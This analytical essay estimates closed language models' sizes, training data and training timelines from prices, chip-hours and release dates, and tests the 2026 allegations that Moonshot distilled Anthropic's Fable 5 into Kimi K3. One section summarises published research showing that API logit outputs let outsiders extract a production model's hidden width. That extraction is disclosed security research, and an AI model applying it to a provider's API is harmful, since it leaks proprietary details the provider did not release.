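Epoch AI used its measurements to compare designs instead. The delay grew faster than prompt length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but roughly in proportion to it for Anthropic's models. Epoch AI concluded that full attention, which covers all earlier tokens, plays a much smaller part in long-prompt processing in Anthropic's models than in OpenAI's.

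### From price to size

The price of a token, minus the provider's profit margin, is roughly what the provider spends on chips to process it. For input tokens, this gives an estimate of size:

active parameters ≈ price per token × (1 − margin) × FLOP per dollar ÷ 2

Estimates of closed models' sizes have differed widely. In late 2024, The Decoder reported that Epoch AI estimated leading models had become smaller than the original GPT-4 and expected the next generation to match or slightly exceed GPT-4's size. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, quoted by Alan Thompson, who keeps a table of model sizes, put OpenAI's o1 at around 200 billion total parameters but said this "could easily be off by a factor of 2". *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimated size from how many obscure facts a model knows, put o1 at 3.5 trillion, about 17 times as many. When Epoch AI estimated the world's capacity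 for generating text in May 2026, it used the open model Kimi K2.6 and acknowledged that little was known about how closed models were designed.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, estimated in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 had 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 had 1.3 trillion. He based these sizes on guesses about training compute rather than on prices. His guess was that Opus 4, which he thought shared its pretraining with Opus 4.8, used about 50,000 H100s in late 2024, and that Mythos 5 used the equivalent of about 200,000 a year later. He then assumed that Anthropic had chosen the size that makes the best use of the available compute. That size grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute gives twice the active parameters. He guessed that Opus 4.8 had 3 trillion total parameters and Mythos 5 had 10 trillion, based on how much would fit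 in the memory of the racks he expected Anthropic to use.

Nesov used prices to check these sizes. For Mythos 5, he assumed GB300 chips that cost $3.30 an hour and ran at 60% utilisation. Processing a million input tokens would take 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.24 chip-hours, and cost $0.79. Generating a million output tokens would cost more, $12.50, because the chips have to keep reading the weights and the users' caches. For Opus 4.8, on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips at $1.23 an hour, he estimated $0.57 for input and $9.00 for output.

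Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5, and $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. The overall margin also depends on the mix of tokens customers buy. Nesov assumed that 2% of tokens were output and that 80–95% of input tokens were cached from earlier requests. Anthropic sells cached tokens at a tenth of the normal input price, and he treated them as free to serve. He calculated gross margins of 83–84% for Opus 4.8 and 88–89% for Mythos 5. SemiAnalysis had put the margin at over 80% for Opus 4.8 and over 85% for Anthropic's API as a whole, so his size estimates were consistent with both figures.

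The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small change in the assumed margin greatly changes the estimated size. The table below reverses Nesov's calculation to solve for active parameters at different overall margins. It keeps his other assumptions, with 90% of input tokens cached. The last column applies the same method to Kimi K3 as if it ran on GB300 chips, using Moonshot's prices of $3 and $15.

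| Assumed overall margin | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 (true size: 104 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 trillion | 11.5 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| 70% | 1.7 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 880 billion |
| 80% | 890 billion | 3.1 trillion | 440 billion |
| 90% | 280 billion | 1.0 trillion | 130 billion |
| 95% | 80 billion | 320 billion | 35 billion |

Raising the margin from 80% to 90% cuts the estimate for Opus 4.8 by about two-thirds. A margin of "over 80%" therefore gives only an upper limit of about 890 billion active parameters, if the other assumptions are right. For K3, a margin of 91% would give the correct size, while Opus 4.8's margin of 84% would give about 300 billion, three times the correct size. Moonshot may also use different chips, which would change every estimate in K3's column.

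The estimate also depends on the size of the cache. Nesov assumed that the number of bytes each token takes up in the cache is 0.2 times the square root of the number of active parameters. He calculated that the multiplier is about 0.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much newer model. If Mythos 5 had a cache as compact as DeepSeek's, the same 88–89% margin would allow more than 4 trillion active parameters.

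Two changes also cast doubt on the idea that Opus 4.8 shares its pretraining with Opus 4. Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with Opus 4.7, which suggests a new base model. Nesov answered that a developer can adapt an existing model to a new tokenizer by retraining its outer layers. Opus 4.5 also cost a third as much as Opus 4 and ran faster, as a smaller model would. Nesov attributed this to Anthropic having received hardware better suited to a model of Opus 4's size. The price cut is consistent with either a smaller model or better hardware.

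Prices can also change when a model's size does not. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, 20% less than Fable 5.1. If Anthropic kept the same margin, its costs fell, perhaps because the model is smaller, but it may have accepted a lower margin instead.

Nesov's size estimates for Opus and Mythos started from assumed training compute, so using them in the operation count to check Anthropic's compute would be circular. Only the margin check uses independent evidence.

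Nesov's estimate for Kimi K3 is easier to judge. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. Before the true figure appeared, Nesov guessed from the published design that K3 had about 65 billion active parameters. K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and that fraction of its 2.8 trillion parameters is 50 billion. He added about 15 billion for the rest of the model. He was nearly right about the experts, but the rest of the model has 55 billion active parameters, including roughly 36 billion in attention. The true total was 1.6 times his guess, so an estimate of K3's training compute based on 65 billion would have been more than a third too low.

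### What API outputs revealed about GPT-3.5-turbo

In 2024 two research groups showed that a model's API outputs could reveal its width exactly or nearly so. To choose each token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, and the width is the length of that list. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in the list. Some APIs returned enough information about the scores for outsiders to work out the width.

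In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, but did not publish it. OpenAI confirmed their results. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated GPT-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make such measurements harder.

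The size of GPT-3.5-turbo was already in dispute. Many people assumed that it had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3. OpenAI had launched it at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models, which suggested a much smaller model, although OpenAI said that improvements across its systems had made serving cheaper. In October 2023 a paper by Microsoft researchers listed the model at 20 billion parameters. They later withdrew the paper, explaining that they had taken the number from a Forbes article and had no direct knowledge of the model's size.

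A dense transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. At a width of 4,096, that is about 200 million per layer, or between 6 and 7 billion for a typical 32-layer model. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggested that GPT-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion parameters if it was dense. A dense model of that width would need about 870 layers to reach GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, while GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a width of 4,096 practically rules out a dense model of GPT-3's size.

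A width of 4,096 does not rule out a mixture-of-experts model, which can gain parameters by adding experts without getting wider. Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B also has a width of 4,096, but it has 47 billion total parameters, 13 billion of them active. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 both have a width of 7,168, yet K3 has about four times as many total parameters and nearly three times as many active ones. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-3.5-turbo.

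## Checking whether the training data could have existed

Calculating the number of operations in a training run requires the model's active parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. An outsider can check a stated token count against other details of the run, or derive one from chip-hours, and then compare it with the amount of text the developer could have obtained.

### Steps, batches and sequence lengths

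A language model trains in steps. At each step it processes a batch of passages, called sequences, and the training program then updates the parameters once. The total therefore follows from three settings:

training tokens = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of steps, batch size and sequence length for a family of open Japanese models. In the first phase of pretraining, the dense model took 3,000,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. That makes 6.3 trillion tokens, which matches the figure in the paper. A second phase of 500,000 steps, with 2,048 sequences per batch, adds 4.2 trillion.

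The two phases total 10.5 trillion tokens, but the paper's abstract gives about 12 trillion. Most of the difference comes from a later stage of 1.2 trillion tokens, which the abstract includes. The published settings files could also mislead an outsider, because some of their step counts are upper limits that the runs never reached.

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million, which implies about 231,000 steps. This is consistent with a chart of the whole run, where the last label on the step axis is 200,000. This kind of check mostly catches mistakes, since a developer who invented a token count could easily calculate a matching number of steps.

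### Tokens of different sizes

Developers use different tokenizers, so a trillion tokens can be more text for one model than for another. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) reports pretraining on 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with a tokenizer that can fit common phrases such as "of the" into a single token. The company measured how many bytes of text each token holds on average:

| Tokenizer | English | Korean | Chinese | Code | Mathematics |
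|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 5.68 | 5.31 | 3.51 | 4.07 | 4.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.73 | 3.34 | 4.20 | 3.80 | 3.86 |
| OpenAI's o200k | 4.70 | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.51 | 4.03 | 4.13 | 3.68 | 3.54 |

A token count can be converted from one tokenizer to another by multiplying it by the ratio of their bytes per token. If Motif 3's data were all English, its 12.5 trillion tokens would be 15.0 trillion in DeepSeek's tokenizer. The same conversion gives 13.4 trillion for code and 10.4 trillion for Chinese. Motif Technologies estimates more than 15 trillion under any of the tokenizers it tested, based on English, Korean and mathematics. That estimate is slightly high, because the data also includes a lot of code.

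The operation count should use tokens from the model's own tokenizer, because the model does its arithmetic once per token, however much text the token holds. With 13.2 billion active parameters, Motif 3's pretraining took about 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and using 15 trillion tokens would overstate this by 20%. Bytes are a better unit for comparing two developers' datasets, or a dataset with the available text.

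Some published figures count distinct data instead of tokens processed. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's database, counts "unique data points". If a model went through its data four times, using such a figure in the operation count would give a quarter of the true compute.

### The most tokens gpt-oss-120b could have processed

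In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the only description of the amount of data is "trillions of tokens". But the card confirms the 2.1 million H100-hours behind the earlier figure of 87 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which assumed 5 billion active parameters and 35% utilisation. With the card's 5.13 billion active parameters and 30% utilisation, the ceiling is lower:

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion × 30% ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

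2.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 5.13 billion) ≈ 73 trillion tokens

The ceiling rises in proportion to utilisation, so at 50% it would be about 122 trillion.

The true number is probably much lower, because OpenAI also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. OpenAI does not make clear whether the 2.1 million hours include this training. For Motif 3, for example, Motif Technologies used separate groups of chips to write answers and to learn from them. The chips that write answers add to the chip-hours but do none of the training that the rule of 6 describes. The company also discarded answers written by an outdated version of the model and did not train on those that ran too long. If a third of gpt-oss-120b's hours went to reinforcement learning, the remaining hours would be enough for at most 49 trillion tokens.

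Few developers publish the chip-hours for each stage of training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is an exception, and lists about 53,000 in total. The main phase of continued pretraining, on 974 billion tokens, took 25,147 chip-hours. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, took 17,205, and the listed reinforcement learning run took 763. An outsider who multiplied the speed of the main pretraining phase by the total hours would get 2.1 trillion tokens, more than twice the true number for that phase.

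Training gpt-oss-120b took almost ten times as many hours as training the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.61 billion active parameters. At 30% utilisation, the smaller model's hours were enough to process roughly 10 trillion tokens. If both models had trained on the same number of tokens, the larger one should have needed only 1.4 times as much compute. Either gpt-oss-120b processed about seven times as many tokens, or much of its time went to work less efficient than pretraining. OpenAI describes one dataset for both models, which slightly favours the second explanation, but the smaller model may have seen only part of the data or started from an existing model.

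### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The study expected developers to be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The estimate already allows for low-quality text and repeated use, so multiplying it by a further allowance for repeated use would count that repetition twice.

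Few claims about general-purpose models come near this limit. The highest token count in the European Commission's examples, 36 trillion, is 12% of the central estimate. The 73 trillion calculated for gpt-oss-120b is also below the interval's lower bound.

The supply of text is a more useful test when a claim is limited to one language, subject or type of licence. Liu and colleagues collected Japanese text as broadly as they could and removed duplicates, which left about 645 billion tokens. A claim to have trained on 10 trillion tokens of distinct Japanese text would require more than 15 times as much, so the developer would have to explain where the text came from. Filtering for quality shrinks the supply further. Liu and colleagues cut 8.9 trillion of their 17.2 trillion tokens of English web text because they scored lowest for educational value.

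A small company can get much of this text from collections that others have published. About 70% of Motif 3's pretraining data, nearly 9 trillion tokens, came from collections that Nvidia had already published. A company's lack of a large data-collection operation is therefore weak evidence against its claimed token count.

### Repeating and rewriting text

A developer with too little text can use it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly the benefit fades and fitted this formula:

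value in new tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over about 10.6 times as much. No number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4 times the original text.

Published sampling rates can make repetition look greater than it was. Liu and colleagues gave some sources a rate of 8 and others a rate of 4. At these rates, their first-phase corpus comes to about 22 trillion tokens, but the phase ended after 6.3 trillion. The model therefore went through the sources with a rate of 8 about 2.3 times, and those with a rate of 4 about 1.2 times. This agrees with their statement that the model had gone through the main Japanese sources about once by then.

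Rewriting training text can work better than repeating it. Kimi Team tested this on an early version of Kimi K2, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different rewritten versions gave 28.9%. The team rewrote each large collection in K2's actual training data at most twice.

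When developers can rewrite text or generate other synthetic data, the amount of training data they can get depends on their compute as well as on how much text already exists. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to select and rewrite mathematical web pages, which produced 67.4 billion tokens. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, generating these tokens took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the dense LLM-jp-4 model.

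Much larger amounts of synthetic text are also affordable. Writing 10 trillion tokens with gpt-oss-120b would take about 10²³ FLOP. If H100s ran at only 5% utilisation, that would be about 580,000 chip-hours, or $1.2 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. Reading the source pages and discarding bad drafts would add to the cost. A developer who claims to have used this much synthetic text would therefore have needed either enough chips to write it or access to another company's model.

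### A million hours of video

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of video. A public dataset lets us estimate how much text that would produce. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of openly licensed text that includes transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of YouTube video. The transcripts take up 21.5 gigabytes, or about 5.4 billion tokens at the paper's rate of four bytes per token. That is about 11,400 tokens per hour, so a million hours would give about 11 billion tokens.

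Estimating from speaking speed gives nearly the same answer. At 150 words a minute and four tokens for every three words, an hour of continuous speech contains 12,000 tokens, and a million hours contain 12 billion. Both estimates are high for ordinary video, because Kandpal and colleagues chose channels with a lot of speech and this calculation assumes that the speech never stops.

OpenAI could easily have transcribed a million hours of video, since a group of researchers without its resources transcribed almost half as much. But those transcripts would contain about 12 billion tokens, only about 0.1% of the 13 trillion in the leaked figures for GPT-4. Filling the whole training set would take about 1.1 billion hours of video, so transcripts cannot have been a large part of GPT-4's data unless OpenAI transcribed far more than a million hours. They may still have been valuable for their conversational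 style or subject matter, and OpenAI may have trained on them more than once.

### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters each on the Common Pile. They trained Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. The first model's settings match the token count in its name, since 478,000 steps with 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step come to 1.0 trillion tokens.

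The Common Pile is advertised as eight terabytes, but filtering reduced it to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. Most of the loss was computer code, which shrank from 4.8 terabytes to 0.26. The researchers then used only a quarter of some large sources, such as patents, so the main training mixture contained about 316 billion distinct tokens. An outsider who used the advertised size and assumed four bytes per token would get two trillion tokens, and might wrongly conclude that the larger model was trained on everything once.

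| | Comma v0.1-1T | Comma v0.1-2T |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average passes over the distinct text | about 3 | about 6 |
| Approximate value in new tokens | 0.9 trillion | 1.6 trillion |

The last row applies Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to each source separately. It is only a rough guide, because they fitted the formula to datasets repeated as a whole. The larger model went through some sources 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues think a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would have worked better. The larger model still averaged 57.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 54.7 for the smaller model and 55.8 for Meta's Llama 2 7B, which also trained on two trillion tokens. The supply of licensed text is therefore consistent with both claims.

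A claim to have trained on 15 trillion tokens from the same filtered collection would be much harder to believe. Training on that many would take about 33 passes over the collection, which by the formula would be worth only about 6.6 trillion new tokens. The developer would need other sources, and synthetic text might not qualify. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text written by models trained on unlicensed data, because it is not settled whether such text can be openly licensed.

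Counting tokens also cannot show that the licences are genuine. People sometimes repost copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues excluded several collections for this reason, but acknowledge that some mislabelled text may remain. Because they published the dataset, outsiders can look for such text.

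## Checking whether there was enough time: Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Dates can also help show how a developer trained a model. If a developer built its model by copying another company's, the copying has to happen between the day the developer could first use that company's model and the day it released its own. In July 2026, US officials and Moonshot AI disagreed about such an interval.

### The shortest possible run

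The hardware count gives the shortest possible training time, which is the training compute divided by the combined speed of the chips at a given utilisation. By this formula, doubling the number of chips halves the time. This eventually stops working, because each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another. To use many more chips efficiently, the developer has to process more text in each step, and there is a limit to how much that helps.

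Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, explain this limit. Each step uses a batch of text to estimate how the parameters should change. A larger batch makes the estimate less noisy, but once the estimate is accurate, more text adds little. The point where the benefit starts to fade is called the critical batch size:

progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

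At the critical batch size, a step makes half the greatest possible progress, so even an unlimited batch could only halve the number of steps. By the same formula, a batch ten times the critical size cuts the number of steps by 45% but uses 5.5 times as many tokens. The formula is a conjecture from a 2018 paper by McCandlish and colleagues, whose experiments showed that the critical batch size rises as a model's loss falls.

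Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the critical batch size might grow only as the sixth root of training compute, so a thousand times more compute would raise it about threefold. If training tokens grow as the square root of compute, the number of steps would rise tenfold, and larger models would need longer runs however many chips their developers had. Developers do use larger batches later in training, when the loss is lower. Liu and colleagues, for example, saved 1.5 million steps by quadrupling the batch size for the second phase of training their dense LLM-jp-4 model.

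The number of steps is not the main constraint on K3's training time. With the batch of 67 million tokens that Moonshot used for Kimi K2, training on 40 trillion tokens would take about 600,000 steps. In vLLM's speed test, K3 took 8.5 milliseconds to write a token, which requires one pass through all its layers. A training step needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take roughly three times as long, so 600,000 steps could in principle take as little as four hours. Real steps are far slower (about 20 seconds for DeepSeek-V3) because each chip has thousands of tokens to process and the chips then have to combine their results.

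Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected that delays in moving data would significantly lower utilisation in three-month runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and would make runs above about 10³¹ FLOP impossible. The highest estimate of K3's training compute given below is 400 times smaller than 10²⁸ FLOP, so an investigator can test claims about K3's timing with the simple formula.

### How long runs usually take

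DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 each appear to have taken roughly two to five months to train, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used three months as their standard case.

Developers then need time for post-training and testing. When Epoch AI compared companies' research spending with the compute in their models, it matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later, because companies use the compute several months before a release.

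Moonshot's own releases came at similar intervals. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026, K2.6 followed 83 days later, and K3 came 87 days after that. K3 was a new and much larger design, so Moonshot may well have started pretraining it before releasing K2.6.

### The dates in the dispute

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing US technology by distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that US officials alleged a large, covert campaign against several US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically the next day, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," giving 1 July as the date Fable went public and 15 July as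 the date K3 launched.

Anthropic first released Fable to the public on 9 June, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Willison (2026), whose script sent Fable a message every minute, lost access at 6:59 pm Pacific time on 12 June, about 81 hours after Nolan's article appeared.

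Xian's date for K3 is also slightly wrong. Moonshot's launch post includes benchmark scores "current as of July 16, 2026", and other accounts date the launch to that day. It may still have been 15 July in the United States when K3 launched.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before K3's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, an earlier model of Fable's class | 100 |
| 20 April | Moonshot releases Kimi K2.6 | 87 |
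| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 37 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | 34 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 15 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 | 0 |

The suspension stopped anyone from collecting new answers from Fable, but not from training on answers already collected. Moonshot had at most about 18 days to collect answers and up to 37 days to train on them. Xian's figure of 15 days is right only if Moonshot collected nothing in June. The public dates don't show whether Moonshot collected anything that month, but Anthropic's records of who used Fable might.

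### Training K3 from scratch in 15 or 37 days

Xian's reply treats the accusation as a claim that Moonshot built all of K3 after Fable came out. Testing that version requires K3's training compute. One input to that figure, the number of active parameters, is well established. Moonshot's technical report gives 104 billion, and the programmer Tim Rots, in *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (2026), rebuilt the design from the report and counted 104.1 billion.

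Neither the launch post nor the technical report's abstract gives the number of training tokens, so the calculation has to assume a range. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which makes 15 trillion a reasonable low estimate for a larger successor. It then made K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). The total, about 30.5 trillion, is a natural middle estimate. The high estimate is 40 trillion, slightly above the largest count in the European Commission's examples.

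The table shows how many H100-equivalents each assumption requires at 40% utilisation:

| Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips for 15 days | Chips for 37 days | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 18,200 | 7,400 | 3,000 |
| 30.5 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 37,100 | 15,000 | 6,200 |
| 40 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 48,600 | 19,700 | 8,100 |

K3's pretraining therefore took about three to eight times as much compute as K2's. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably above it unless Moonshot used barely more text than it did for K2.

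Moonshot also reports that K3 has about 2.5 times K2's "scaling efficiency", a measure of how good a model Moonshot gets from a given amount of compute. Higher scaling efficiency does not reduce the number of operations per token, so dividing the chip counts by 2.5 would be a mistake.

The chip counts for 15 and 37 days are too low for a real project, because they leave no time for anything except pretraining. If post-training, testing and preparing the launch took only ten days in total, a project that began on 9 June would have had 27 days for pretraining and needed 10,100 to 27,000 chips. A project that began on 1 July would have had five days and needed 55,000 to 146,000. Very large clusters also tend to run less efficiently. With K2's batch size, each of 48,600 chips would process about 1,400 tokens per step, compared with about 31,000 per chip for DeepSeek-V3.

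On the other hand, 8-bit arithmetic could halve the number of chips needed at the same utilisation, and a developer with enough chips could pretrain K3 in a month. The dates alone therefore do not rule it out. Whether Moonshot could have done it depends on its chip supply, including the GB300 chips it has allegedly used.

Other evidence makes a start after 9 June very unlikely. According to Moonshot's launch post, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising chip code late in development, so a usable version existed well before the launch. Moonshot is the only source for this, but outsiders can see that the company also had to finish K3 in time to run it on dozens of benchmarks, some of which allow up to 24 hours for each attempt.

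Starting from an existing model or having earlier access to an Anthropic model, two of the usual ways around a time limit, would do little to support the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable. Moonshot could not have saved time by starting from another developer's open model, because no earlier open model was as large as K3. It could have started from its own base model, but that base would not have come from Fable. Earlier access to Mythos Preview would have allowed up to 100 days, enough to pretrain K3 on 2,700 to 7,300 chips. But Anthropic had initially considered that model too dangerous to release to the public, and the officials named Fable in their accusation.

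### Fine-tuning K3 on Fable's answers

Distillation does not require training a model from scratch, so Moonshot could have pretrained K3 on ordinary data over the spring and then fine-tuned it on answers from Fable. The next table uses the same formula to show how long different amounts of training would take on 2,048 H100s, a cluster the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3.

| Training on K3 | Tokens | Time on 2,048 H100s |
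|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a dataset the size of DeepSeek-R1's | 4.3 billion | 55 minutes |
| Fine-tuning on a dataset nearly five times as large | 20 billion | 4.3 hours |
| An extra stage of pretraining | 1 trillion | 9 days |
| Full pretraining, low estimate | 15 trillion | 134 days |
| Full pretraining, high estimate | 40 trillion | 356 days |

The cluster would also have enough memory. With common training settings, a model needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, which comes to 45 terabytes for K3. 2,048 H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 164 terabytes in total.

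Fine-tuning is less efficient than pretraining, but even at 5% utilisation instead of 40%, training on 20 billion tokens would take only a day and a half. Moonshot could have done it several times between 1 July and the launch, so Xian's 15 days do not rebut this kind of accusation.

How much Fable could have influenced K3 depends on when Fable's answers entered the training. Developers usually start post-training with supervised fine-tuning, then use reinforcement learning. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into a single model. Moonshot was distilling its own models, so this is not an admission of what the US officials alleged. If Fable's answers were used in the initial fine-tuning, Moonshot had to complete all the later stages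 before 16 July.

DeepSeek's experience gives a rough idea of the minimum time for those stages. Its reinforcement learning for R1 took 80 hours on 512 chips. K3 has 2.8 times as many active parameters, so the same amount of training would take about 56 hours on 2,048 chips. K3's training probably took much longer. During training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual machines in which K3 practised tasks. To create them all after 1 July, Moonshot would have had to start an average of 40 every second. If it had collected answers in Fable's first three days and started creating sandboxes after 12 June, the average would have been 17 per second.

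These rates are high but possible for a company running many machines in parallel. Adding Fable's answers near the end of K3's training would have been simpler, but they could then have influenced less of the model.

Having enough time for fine-tuning is almost no evidence that Moonshot did it. A developer with a finished base model and a few thousand chips has time for a few hours of fine-tuning whether or not it copies anyone, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But for pretraining, the dates are strong evidence against Fable being the foundation of K3.

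Some commentators who believe that Moonshot distilled Fable accept this distinction. The LessWrong post *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* says that distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", is clearly part of the explanation for K3's performance but nowhere near all of it. It also cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the leading models, and adds that K3's post-training was closer. Either late distillation or good post-training by Moonshot's own engineers would produce this pattern.

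In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They listed supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering and mathematics as the targets of Moonshot's distillation, all of which would fit a late stage of training. But they also described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' model development. If "core" includes pretraining, the dates make that hard to believe for Fable and K3.

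Fable's release dates do not limit what Moonshot could have taken from older models. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 was available for 290 days before K3's launch, long enough to pretrain K3 on 950 to 2,500 chips. Text from these models could have gone into any stage of K3's training, so Xian's argument would not rebut the allegation that Moonshot used it.

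### Teachers that came out after their students

The agencies list twelve US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so they came out too late for the original V3 and R1. If the agencies meant later versions of these two, there are several candidates, some with a date added to the old name and others with new version numbers. The table matches each US model with the first main DeepSeek release that came out after it.

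| Teacher | Teacher's release | First possible student | Student's release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | V3 | 26 December 2024 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 28 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 17 April 2025 | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 41 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 43 days |
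| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 16 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 14 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 63 days |

Even the shortest gaps leave enough time for fine-tuning. V3's cluster could train V3 on a dataset the size of R1's in about 22 minutes, although collecting the answers and testing the result would take longer. If the agencies meant the whole V3 and R1 families, every teacher in the table could have contributed to some version.

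That reading has two problems. The agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which points to the original model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also does not fit their time frame, whichever student model they meant, because it came out at the end of September. Stretching "mid-2025" to late August would include GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5. At least one of the dates or names must be wrong, unless DeepSeek had access to Sonnet 4.5 months before its release, which the agencies do not allege.

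At least nine of the twelve teachers came out too late to have saved DeepSeek any money on V3's original $5.6 million run. "GPT-4 Mini" would be a tenth if the name means GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, but it could also mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.

MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. According to the agencies, the company distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, in late 2025 to improve its M2 model. But MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. The agencies could plausibly be referring to a later version, since MiniMax released M2.1 in December. The claim that Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 doesn't have this problem, because GPT-4o came out 14 months before K2.

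Despite these mismatches, the companies may still have distilled the listed models. The agencies may have had good evidence of large-scale access and then attributed it to the best-known model in each family. But an investigator cannot use the list to show which teacher contributed to which release without dated records of the exchanges and the exact version of the student.

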